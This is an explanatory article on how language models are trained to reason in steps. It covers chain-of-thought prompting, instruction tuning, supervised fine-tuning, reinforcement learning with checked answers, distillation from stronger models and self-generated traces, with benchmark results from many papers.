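# How training teaches language models to reason in steps: instruction tuning, chain-of-thought data and reinforcement learning

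## What does it mean to train a model to reason in steps?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training one to reason in steps means adjusting it so that, before answering a hard question, it writes out intermediate steps that make a right answer more likely. These steps are usually called a chain of thought, and one written instance is a reasoning trace. Researchers had tried versions of the idea on mathematics problems for years before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Most of the industry then adopted the idea, and models trained this way became commonly known as "reasoning models".

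### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. To generate text, software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Pretraining produces a base model by setting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, as it learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text, most of it from the web.

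A base model continues documents rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training methods, gives the example of a base model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy. In another example, Llama 3.1 405B Base received the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly supplied George W. Bush, but because it had not learned to stop after answering, it drifted to the governor of Florida, John McCain and the numbering of the year 2009.

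Post-training is all the training a base model goes through after pretraining. It was once a light finishing stage. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a set of slides for a talk at Cornell University, reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. By that estimate, the share for pretraining falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%.

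### Why written steps help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer runs through the stack once to produce each token. Much of the work inside a layer runs in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the previous one. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can do in sequence to produce a token, and this limit is the same whether the token is a comma or the answer to a hard math problem.

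*Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) estimates how many extra tokens a model needs when a task takes more sequential operations than the model has layers. If the task takes D operations and the model has L layers, a single pass covers only L of the operations. Each generated token joins the input and enters the next pass at the first layer, so the model can store its progress there and do another L operations. The task therefore needs about D/L extra tokens, or ten for 400 operations and 40 layers. The paper's tokens are vectors that stand in for written words, but the same principle applies to ordinary words, which store progress less efficiently because they hold only what the vocabulary can express.

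*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can settle in a fixed number of parallel stages. If the same transformer may write T intermediate tokens, and its internal vectors grow slowly with the length of the input, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The researchers also trained transformers on four artificial tasks. One of them, modular addition, splits easily into parallel parts. The other three were composing permutations, evaluating a logical circuit and repeatedly squaring a number, where each squaring needs the previous result. On these three, transformers without written steps needed great depth or failed, while those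 with written steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

The length of the chain matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little to what a transformer can compute. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can detect. All of these theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting, or that a model will write the right steps when it has room for them.

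### Prompting and training

The two ways to get a model to write steps are prompting and training. Prompting changes only the input, while training changes the model's weights, and that change persists regardless of what the next user types.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known prompting experiment, described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight word problems with worked solutions before the question they wanted the model to answer. One test question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the examples showed only answers, the model replied 27. When they included the reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a set of such word problems, this prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models, and PaLM 540B scored higher than a version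 of GPT-3 that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for the task. On single-step problems, the prompt helped very little or lowered scores.

To check whether extra computation alone explained the gain, the same team had LaMDA 137B, a Google model, write dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. Accuracy was about the same as without any steps. It was also about the same when the model gave its reasoning after the answer, which counts against the idea that the examples merely call up relevant knowledge. The dots result fits the argument about depth quite well, because the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out and so can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. However, the correctness of the examples seems to matter less than one might expect. Li and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which examples with faulty reasoning still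 helped, as did the bare instruction to think step by step. Apparently the examples work in good part by getting the model to write steps at all.

In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (individual weights) or more, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains. This limit made training attractive. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, was trained on a larger model's responses to 400,000 prompts. It then scored 60% on a competition far harder than grade-school arithmetic. Pretraining had also improved a great deal since 2022, so training on reasoning traces doesn't explain all of the difference. But a model of that size can now write useful steps without any examples in the prompt.

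### Three signals to learn from

Post-training needs some signal of what a good response is, and developers use three.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which someone supplies a prompt with a suitable response and training makes the model more likely to produce that response. When the data cover many tasks phrased as instructions, SFT is usually called instruction tuning. When the responses contain worked solutions, the model has reasoning traces to imitate.

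Alternatively, people can compare two responses and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these comparisons to score new responses, and the language model then learns to write responses that get high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits requests that have no answer key and call for clear, helpful responses, such as explaining opportunity cost, an example from Lambert.

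The remaining signal is a check of the answer. If the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short program can extract the final number from the response, compare it with 77 and return 1 or 0. For code, the program runs the model's function against test cases. Training that uses these checks as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

People often use "RLHF" loosely for any reinforcement learning applied to a language model. Strictly, it means learning from human preferences, whereas the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models since late 2024 relies mainly on checked answers. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use checked answers successfully, and adds that reasoning models still go through a good deal of RLHF. According to *RLSR* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, the two methods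 pursue the same objective and differ only in how they define the reward.

### What each method optimises

Write x for the prompt, y for a response of T tokens, and π for the model's probabilities. The SFT loss for one example is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the response tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training lowers the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in a response. Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, so the loss is 3.10. Most of the loss comes from the third token, which had the lowest probability, so most of the correction applies to that prediction. Pretraining uses the same formula, but here the sum usually leaves out the prompt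 because the aim is to produce responses, not to predict users' questions.

The loss measures only the probability the model assigns to the response in the data set, not whether the answer is right. It gives a number that decides the answer the same weight as a comma. Assigning a high probability to a different but equally correct solution does not reduce the loss.

Reinforcement learning starts from the other end. The model writes its own response, a reward r(x, y) grades it, and training raises the reward that the model can expect on average:

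$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

Here D is the collection of prompts, and the expression under the E means that the model itself generates the responses. Developers often subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the model close to its starting version.

SFT and reinforcement learning change a model's weights in similar ways. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the update for each method. In its simplest form, the reinforcement learning update for a sampled response is the SFT update for that response multiplied by the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model is in effect fine-tuned on only its own correct responses. Practical algorithms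 typically also make responses that score below average less likely. The two methods still differ in who wrote the text and in what determines how strongly each response affects the update.

### On-policy and off-policy data

In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model that chooses actions, which here are tokens. On-policy data is text generated by the model being trained, while off-policy data comes from any other source, such as a human expert or a stronger model. Distillation means training a student model on the outputs or probabilities of a teacher model.

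For the question 5 + 2 × 3, an off-policy example might read "2 × 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 11", and the model learns to reproduce it. In on-policy training, the model writes its own attempt, perhaps "5 + 2 = 7, and 7 × 3 = 21", and the check returns 0. This attempt exposes a mistake that the model actually makes. The off-policy example doesn't include the step "5 + 2 = 7", so it gives the model no practice in noticing that mistake or recovering from it. The problem grows in long solutions, because after one early error the model has to continue from steps that its training examples never covered.

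On-policy data also has a drawback, which Thinking Machines illustrates with a student model that also answers 21. The feedback shows that 21 is wrong, but not whether the mistake was in the order of operations or the arithmetic, because the whole response gets a single verdict, however long it is. The company compares this to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won. Off-policy imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are instructive but are played in positions a beginner will rarely reach.

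SFT mostly uses off-policy data, and reinforcement learning mostly uses on-policy data. But a developer can also sample many solutions from a model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the same model on them, which is SFT on the model's own text. Usage of the terms also varies. Strictly, on-policy data comes from the current version of the model, but work on preferences often counts text from a slightly earlier version too, as Lambert notes.

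### Two senses of "internalise"

Researchers sometimes say that training makes a model internalise reasoning, and they can mean two quite different things.

In one sense, training a model to reason in steps means teaching it to produce useful steps unprompted. In 2022, users had to supply worked examples or ask the model to think step by step. Reasoning models write out their steps by default because training has built this behavior into their weights.

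In the other sense, the model carries out the steps without writing them. The intermediate results exist only in its internal activity, and it outputs only the answer, perhaps after some filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) examines when a transformer can learn to use meaningless filler tokens for hidden computation, which LaMDA did not do when it was only prompted with dots.

To tell the two apart, researchers can prevent the model from writing anything before its answer. Its accuracy on hard problems should drop if it has internalised reasoning only in the first sense, and hold if it has done so in the second. The limit on depth suggests that internalising reasoning in the second sense is harder, at least for problems with more sequential steps than the network has layers.

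### The benchmarks

This research often uses three sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K contains word problems that take several steps of everyday arithmetic, like the one about the apples. MATH contains competition-style problems with worked solutions. Many papers use a subset of 500 of these, which *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training teams of models, describes as held out from training. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong school students. *SOD* (2026), a paper on small models that act as agents, describes its format as two sessions of 15 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, which makes automatic marking easy.

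The leading models of 2026 score so high on all three benchmarks that the benchmarks are no longer useful for measuring the frontier. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists scores on AIME 2026, the hardest of the three, of 97.7% for Beam, 97.1% for Inkling and 99.2% for GLM 5.2. The benchmarks are still useful for comparing training methods on small open models, which have room to improve. The 8-billion-parameter model at Thinking Machines still missed four in ten AIME problems after its fine-tuning.

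Small differences between scores can be misleading. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Careful researchers therefore average over many attempts; *TeamTR* makes 64 at each problem. Some also report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Leaked test questions can also distort scores. Lambert warns that many early experiments with checked answers used Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models, whose pretraining data may have included benchmark problems or close variants of them. In some of those experiments, scores rose even when the rewards were random, so a gain on one of these models is weaker evidence for a training method than the same gain on a model whose training data can be inspected.

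## What does instruction tuning teach about reasoning?

Early instruction tuning involved very little reasoning. Researchers took existing sets of labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and rewrote them as instructions with short answers. Models tuned on these became much better at doing what a prompt asked, including on kinds of task they hadn't been trained on. Getting them to work through a problem in steps usually required training them on responses that contained steps.

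### How an instruction-tuning set is built

A template turns a labelled example into a prompt and a response. Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and each example has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. One template in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) turns the premise and hypothesis into a question about whether the hypothesis is also true if the premise is true, and turns the label into "yes", "maybe" or "no". With the premise "The dog is asleep" and the hypothesis "The dog is running", the response is "no".

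Each data set gets several templates so that the model doesn't depend on one wording. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten for each of their 62 data sets. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. They also used at most 30,000 examples from any data set so that the largest ones didn't dominate the training data. Sanh and colleagues asked other researchers to contribute templates and encouraged variety. In one contributed template, the user is an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two questions.

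Training then applies the SFT loss to the response only. In most of these data sets the response is a word or a short phrase, which leaves no room for reasoning. The difference is easy to see in a word problem that Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use as an illustration, shown here in two forms:

| Form | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
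| Answer only | A boy has 5 cards. His brother has 3 fewer. How many do they have together? | 7 |
| Step by step | The same question, with a request to reason step by step | The brother has 5 − 3 = 2 cards. Together they have 5 + 2 = 7 cards. The answer is 7. |

In the first form, the model has to work out how many cards the brother has without writing the number down, and the loss measures only how probable the model made the 7. In the second, the loss also covers the subtraction, so the model practises writing down the 2 before using it. When the steps are long, they have many more tokens than the answer and make up most of the loss. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the steps out of the loss so that they don't outweigh the answer.

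### Transfer to unseen tasks

Wei and colleagues built their model, FLAN, from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted their data sets into twelve clusters by type of task. To test FLAN on inference, they tuned it on the other clusters, minus the closely related data sets on paraphrasing. They did the same for each cluster they tested, so a good score couldn't come from practice on a similar data set.

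The main tests were zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no solved examples. (A few-shot prompt contains some.) FLAN scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets. The instructions were important. The same base model did much worse on unseen tasks when the researchers tuned it on inputs and outputs without instructions, or with only the name of the task and data set in front of each input.

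Sanh and colleagues trained a much smaller model, T0, with 11 billion parameters. They held out four types of task from training, and T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 data sets used to test them. When they increased the number of templates per data set from one to an average of 5.7, the median score rose on 8 of the 11.

The two teams got opposite results for small models. Wei and colleagues tried five sizes and found that tuning helped at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered scores on unseen tasks at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity. But Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the lower scores. They suggested that the difference came from their more varied templates and their base model, a version of T5, which had learned to fill gaps in text before it learned to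 continue text.

Most of these tasks require a single judgement, so they reveal little about multi-step reasoning. T0 and its variants did beat a set of Google baseline models on 13 of 14 tasks, including logic puzzles, from a collection of difficult tests called BIG-bench. The exception was StrategyQA, whose questions typically take several unstated steps to answer.

### Adding reasoning to the mixture

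The Flan Collection expanded the training set to 1,836 tasks and included step-by-step responses for a small share of them. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) measured what those responses contributed by tuning one copy of a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without the reasoning data. The table gives zero-shot scores first and few-shot scores second. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) consists of 23 tasks on which an earlier large model had done worse than people, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

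| Test | With reasoning data | Without reasoning data |
|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning data sets | 35.8 / 34.1 | 28.8 / 24.6 |
| BBH, writing steps | 33.9 / 35.2 | 18.2 / 12.0 |
| BBH, answering directly | 26.2 / 39.3 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| MMLU | 50.3 / 52.4 | 47.5 / 46.9 |
| Tasks included in training | 73.8 / 74.8 | 73.3 / 73.2 |

Instruction tuning without reasoning data didn't teach the model to use written steps well. Its few-shot score on BBH was 30.0 when it answered directly and 12.0 when it wrote steps first. Adding reasoning data raised the score with written steps to 35.2, although answering directly still scored slightly higher. In the zero-shot setting, written steps scored higher than direct answers. For a model this small, the reasoning data made written steps usable but not always better than answering directly.

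Kim and colleagues (2023) went further with the CoT Collection, which added chains of thought to the remaining Flan tasks and came to 1.84 million examples, according to *Abstraction-of-Thought Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Hong and colleagues used the same 216 data sets to test a different style of reasoning, in which each step gives its purpose before the details. To count the fruit on a shopping list, the model first writes that it will add up the fruit, then computes 1 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 10. On many BBH tasks, models tuned on these responses did substantially better than models tuned on ordinary chains of thought. How a solution is organised therefore seems to matter, as well as whether it has steps.

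### When tuning makes mathematics worse

Fine-tuning can also damage reasoning that a model already does well. Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of three models that could reason when prompted (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on medical questions, common-sense questions about everyday situations, and grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For Llama, the medical set had 10,178 questions from US medical licensing exams (MedQA), and the common-sense set had 23,000 questions about short passages (CosmosQA). The medical and common-sense examples gave only answers. The mathematics examples included the steps, because training on the answers alone had failed to raise accuracy.

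They then asked every copy for step-by-step solutions. All three models were less accurate on GSM8K than before tuning, and across the data sets the losses were generally larger for Llama than for GPT-4. When the researchers asked for only the answer, the GPT models mostly improved, whichever data they were tuned on, but Llama became less accurate on GSM8K after tuning on MedQA or CosmosQA.

In one example, the reasoning broke down badly. The task was to find how many bags of wheat a trader sold at $30 each, given that each bag cost $20 plus $2 for transport and the total profit was $400. The original Llama model calculated a profit of $8 a bag and correctly answered 50. A fine-tuned copy left out the transport cost and got 40, then kept calculating until it reached 29, and repeated over and over that the trader must have sold 29 bags. In the Llama copies tuned on MedQA or CosmosQA, the written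 steps also had less influence on the final answer.

The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The medical data differed from GSM8K in subject as well as in having no steps, and the experiment had no version with medical reasoning to separate the two. For Llama, the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was also 20 times higher on MedQA than on GSM8K, so some of the harm may come from larger changes to the model. Still, Yu and colleagues cite several other studies in which models tuned without chains of thought got much worse at reasoning or generalised poorly, so the missing steps are probably part of the explanation.

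### Does tuning teach only format and style?

*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use. The paper tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people often liked its responses as much as those of heavily trained commercial models. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses. The models picked up ChatGPT's style and human raters liked their responses, but they hardly improved on tasks that the training data didn't cover.

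FLAN's translation scores fit this hypothesis well. Its base model, LaMDA-PT, scored 7.2 on translating French into English, measured by BLEU, which compares a translation with human ones on a scale up to 100. Five examples in the prompt raised that score to 34.7. FLAN scored 35.5 without any examples, although its tuning included no translation. The base model could evidently translate already, and tuning had about the same effect as the examples. Similarly, T0's median accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending for a passage, rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and left just the passage to complete.

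Other results fit less well with the view that instruction tuning teaches format and brings out abilities the model already has. On the first round of ANLI, an inference test where guessing would get 33.3%, LaMDA-PT scored 39.6% without examples and 39.0% with five, while FLAN averaged 47.7%. If LaMDA-PT already had the ability, the examples didn't bring it out. Longpre and colleagues also found that for every model except the smallest, MMLU scores kept rising as they added tasks, up to the full collection, though learning a format should take far fewer. In their experiment with reasoning data, scores also rose on tests where the model answered directly, without writing steps.

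Format and ability are also hard to separate in reasoning. Writing 5 − 3 = 2 before giving the total is a matter of format, but it also gives the model an intermediate result to build on. Even if tuning taught a model only the habit of writing such steps, the model could solve problems that it couldn't solve before. So the hypothesis may be roughly right about where knowledge comes from but understate how much a change of format can help.

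### Instruct and thinking models

Developers now often release two versions of a model, an "instruct" version that answers directly and a "thinking" version that writes a reasoning trace first. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company JetBrains made such a pair. Mellum 2 is a coding model that uses 2.5 billion of its 12 billion parameters for each token. Its pretraining data already included instructions and reasoning, as is now common, so it is harder to tell what fine-tuning adds.

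Both versions started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and the same fine-tuning data. For Instruct, the developers deleted the reasoning traces and computed the loss on every response in a conversation. For Thinking, they dropped conversations that had no trace and computed the loss only on the final response and its trace. They also split long conversations into as many as five examples, each ending at a different response. The developers then trained each version separately with reinforcement learning, mostly on answers that a program could check.

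| Test | Instruct, after SFT | Thinking, after SFT | Instruct, after RL | Thinking, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 30.9 | 75.1 | 37.2 | 69.9 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 41.7 | 58.4 |
| GSM-Plus (word problems) | 73.0 | 62.6 | 80.5 | 87.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 38.9 | 39.9 | 40.9 | 57.6 |

After fine-tuning alone, Thinking was far better than Instruct at programming but worse at mathematics. The gap on AIME was only about six problems out of 60, but Thinking also scored lower on GSM-Plus. Kojic and colleagues suggest that the model needed to practise mathematics during reinforcement learning before its traces became reliable in that subject. After that stage, Thinking was ahead on all four tests. However, the versions differed in more than their traces. Thinking processed about 167 billion tokens during fine-tuning,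 against 47 billion for Instruct, and its length limit during reinforcement learning was two and a half times as high.

The developers also had difficulty stopping the Instruct version from reasoning at length. In an early run of reinforcement learning, it began writing out its reasoning in the answer itself, with sentences that started "But wait" or "Wait, perhaps I missed a case". Near the end of that run, its average mathematics response contained 7.3 words of this kind. Rewarding correct answers had evidently pushed the model towards longer reasoning. The developers then reduced the reward for correct answers that had too many of these words, and the average fell to 0.6.

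A single model can also learn both behaviors from fine-tuning data that mixes responses with and without reasoning traces, using a marker in the prompt to indicate which kind should follow. Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025) learned to switch between them this way. Other models offer more than two settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, comes in three sizes with five or six effort settings each (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). The Ultra setting uses about the same effort as Max but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner.

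## How are chain-of-thought datasets made, and what do models learn from them?

People wrote the first large sets of reasoning traces by hand, which was slow and expensive. Researchers then tried collecting traces from the model they were training, and today they usually collect them from a stronger model. They have also damaged and reworded traces to find out which features a model learns from. Traces with many errors can still be useful.

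### Solutions written by people and programs

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 word problems and solutions written by human workers, who were asked to explain as much of their work as possible. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The solution is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, then 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, then 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each. The researchers also marked each calculation so that a calculator could fill in the result, because their models often got the arithmetic wrong.

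The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the 7,500 training problems. The 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on full solutions, but only 5.2% when trained on final answers alone. The 175-billion-parameter model did better, but the researchers estimated that it would need at least a hundred times as much data, or about 750,000 handwritten solutions, to reach 80%.

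If a task has a known procedure, a program can write the steps instead. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) gave models a "scratchpad", a stretch of text for intermediate results before the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text adds 9 and 7, writes 6 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, and then gives 86. The researchers fine-tuned models on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned to add with the scratchpad, but even the largest, with a billion parameters, failed without it. The scratchpad models also solved some sums with nine and ten digits, and the larger ones solved more of them.

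Scratchpads didn't always help. Nye and colleagues also trained a 137-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs by writing out the variables after each line. On simple artificial programs, its accuracy was 41.5% with the steps and 20% without. On more varied programs that people had written, with training examples from only 374 tasks, accuracy was 5% with the steps and 10% without. The scratchpad did significantly better after the researchers added traces of programs that the model itself had written, so a model probably needs many examples to learn a complicated format. Running a program always gives a correct trace, but someone has to know the procedure in advance, and word problems rarely come with a procedure.

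### A model's own solutions

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with only a few worked examples and a large set of questions with answers but no solutions. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats four steps:

1. Show the current model the worked examples and have it attempt every training question.
2. Keep the traces that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for a new trace. If the new trace reaches the answer, keep it, but delete the hint from the prompt.
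4. Fine-tune the original base model on all the traces from steps 2 and 3, then return to step 1 with the resulting model.

The loop ends when accuracy stops improving. Training restarts from the original model each time, which helps to avoid overfitting. The hints are needed because a model that learns only from questions it can already solve eventually runs out of new ones to learn from. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The hint marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model has to explain why. The hint is then removed from the prompt, so the training example looks as if the model had worked out the answer alone.

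Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, each with five possible answers.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

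On CommonsenseQA, the final score was close to the 73.0% achieved by a GPT-3 model 30 times larger, which other researchers had fine-tuned on answers alone. Hints raised the share of training questions with a usable trace from about 70% to 87%. They also sped up learning. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%.

The results on GSM8K were weaker. The loop produced usable traces for only 29% of the training questions, and hints accounted for just 0.5%. The final score was about half of what Cobbe and colleagues got by training a different model of the same size on human-written solutions. STaR saved much human work, but it did not replace good solutions for a model this weak at mathematics.

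Checking only the final answer can also let bad reasoning into the training data. On a question with five options, a model that guesses is right one time in five, and the trace behind each correct guess is kept. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied solutions instead of giving hints, but this made the results worse because more traces reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The method also needs a model that already does better than chance, and GPT-2 couldn't start the loop even on addition.

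Researchers still give models hints and then delete them. Hong and colleagues included the correct answer when they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for the traces in their data set, then checked that each trace reached it. If a trace failed, the model got ten more tries. They kept 348,000 traces, and 96 of the 100 they inspected by hand were valid. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, use a similar idea during reinforcement learning. While the model keeps failing a problem, they gradually reveal more of a reference solution, and they withdraw the help once it succeeds. Like Zelikman and colleagues, they leave the hint out of the prompt when they train on the improved response, so that the model doesn't learn to rely on help it won't get in use.

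### Traces from a stronger model

A stronger model can supply traces for problems that the student can't solve at all. *Orca* (Mukherjee et al., 2023), an early large-scale example, used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer questions from the Flan Collection and explain their answers, often step by step. A 13-billion-parameter student trained on about six million of these responses roughly matched ChatGPT on BBH, whereas the students in the imitation experiments of Gudibande and colleagues had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. *Orca* used many more responses than those experiments, and its responses contained far more of the reasoning behind each answer.

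The method also worked for very small models on narrow tasks. For *TinyGSM* (2023), GPT-3.5-Turbo generated word problems in the style of GSM8K and solved them in Python. Fine-tuning on this data raised the GSM8K score of Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, from 44.6% to 68.2%.

The best-known teacher is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses to each prompt from a partly trained version of the model and kept only the correct ones. Programs checked many of the answers, and DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, compared some of the others with a reference answer. The researchers also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which they added 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing, translation and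 factual questions.

These traces are very different from the solutions in GSM8K. The mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens and read like someone thinking aloud. In one, the model simplifies a long sum to √(n⁴ + 289), writes "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps", and rechecks its derivation before continuing.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on the 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

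| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 65.9% |

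The smallest student scored three times as high on AIME as GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models that answered without a long trace. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning on checked answers, without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps it scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the student of the same size. Distillation therefore seems to work better for a small model, though the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. That teacher, R1, learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, and Guo and colleagues expect that going beyond the best existing models will take more of it.

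*OpenThoughts* (Guha et al., 2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build an open data set of this kind. The final data set has 1.2 million examples, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them scored 53% on AIME 2025. Some findings went against common practice. None of the methods for filtering out wrong answers helped significantly, but sampling up to 16 responses to the same question helped. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself gets higher scores.

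### Results from a thousand examples

Some teams needed far less data. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. The model then scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, or 56.7% when the researchers extended its reasoning whenever it would have stopped too early. *LIMO* (Ye et al., 2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao et al., 2025) fine-tuned the same model on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, raising its score from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 84.8% to 90.8% on MATH-500.

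A thousand examples can't cover much mathematics, so most of the knowledge must have been in the model already. The model's score of 84.8% on MATH-500 before any of this training supports that. *LIMO* tested the idea more directly by training an older Qwen model of the same size on the same examples. The older model had seen less mathematics in pretraining, and of lower quality, and it reached only about 10% on AIME.

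Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across eight student models. They gave each original model many attempts at problems from OlympiadBench and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. After fine-tuning, models solved about as many problems in one long attempt as the originals did in 2 to 16. The original Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of the problems in eight attempts, and fine-tuning barely improved it. So a small set of long traces may mainly teach a model to solve in one attempt what it could already solve in several. The same team also got similar gains by training fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, which suggests that the model didn't need to learn much new knowledge.

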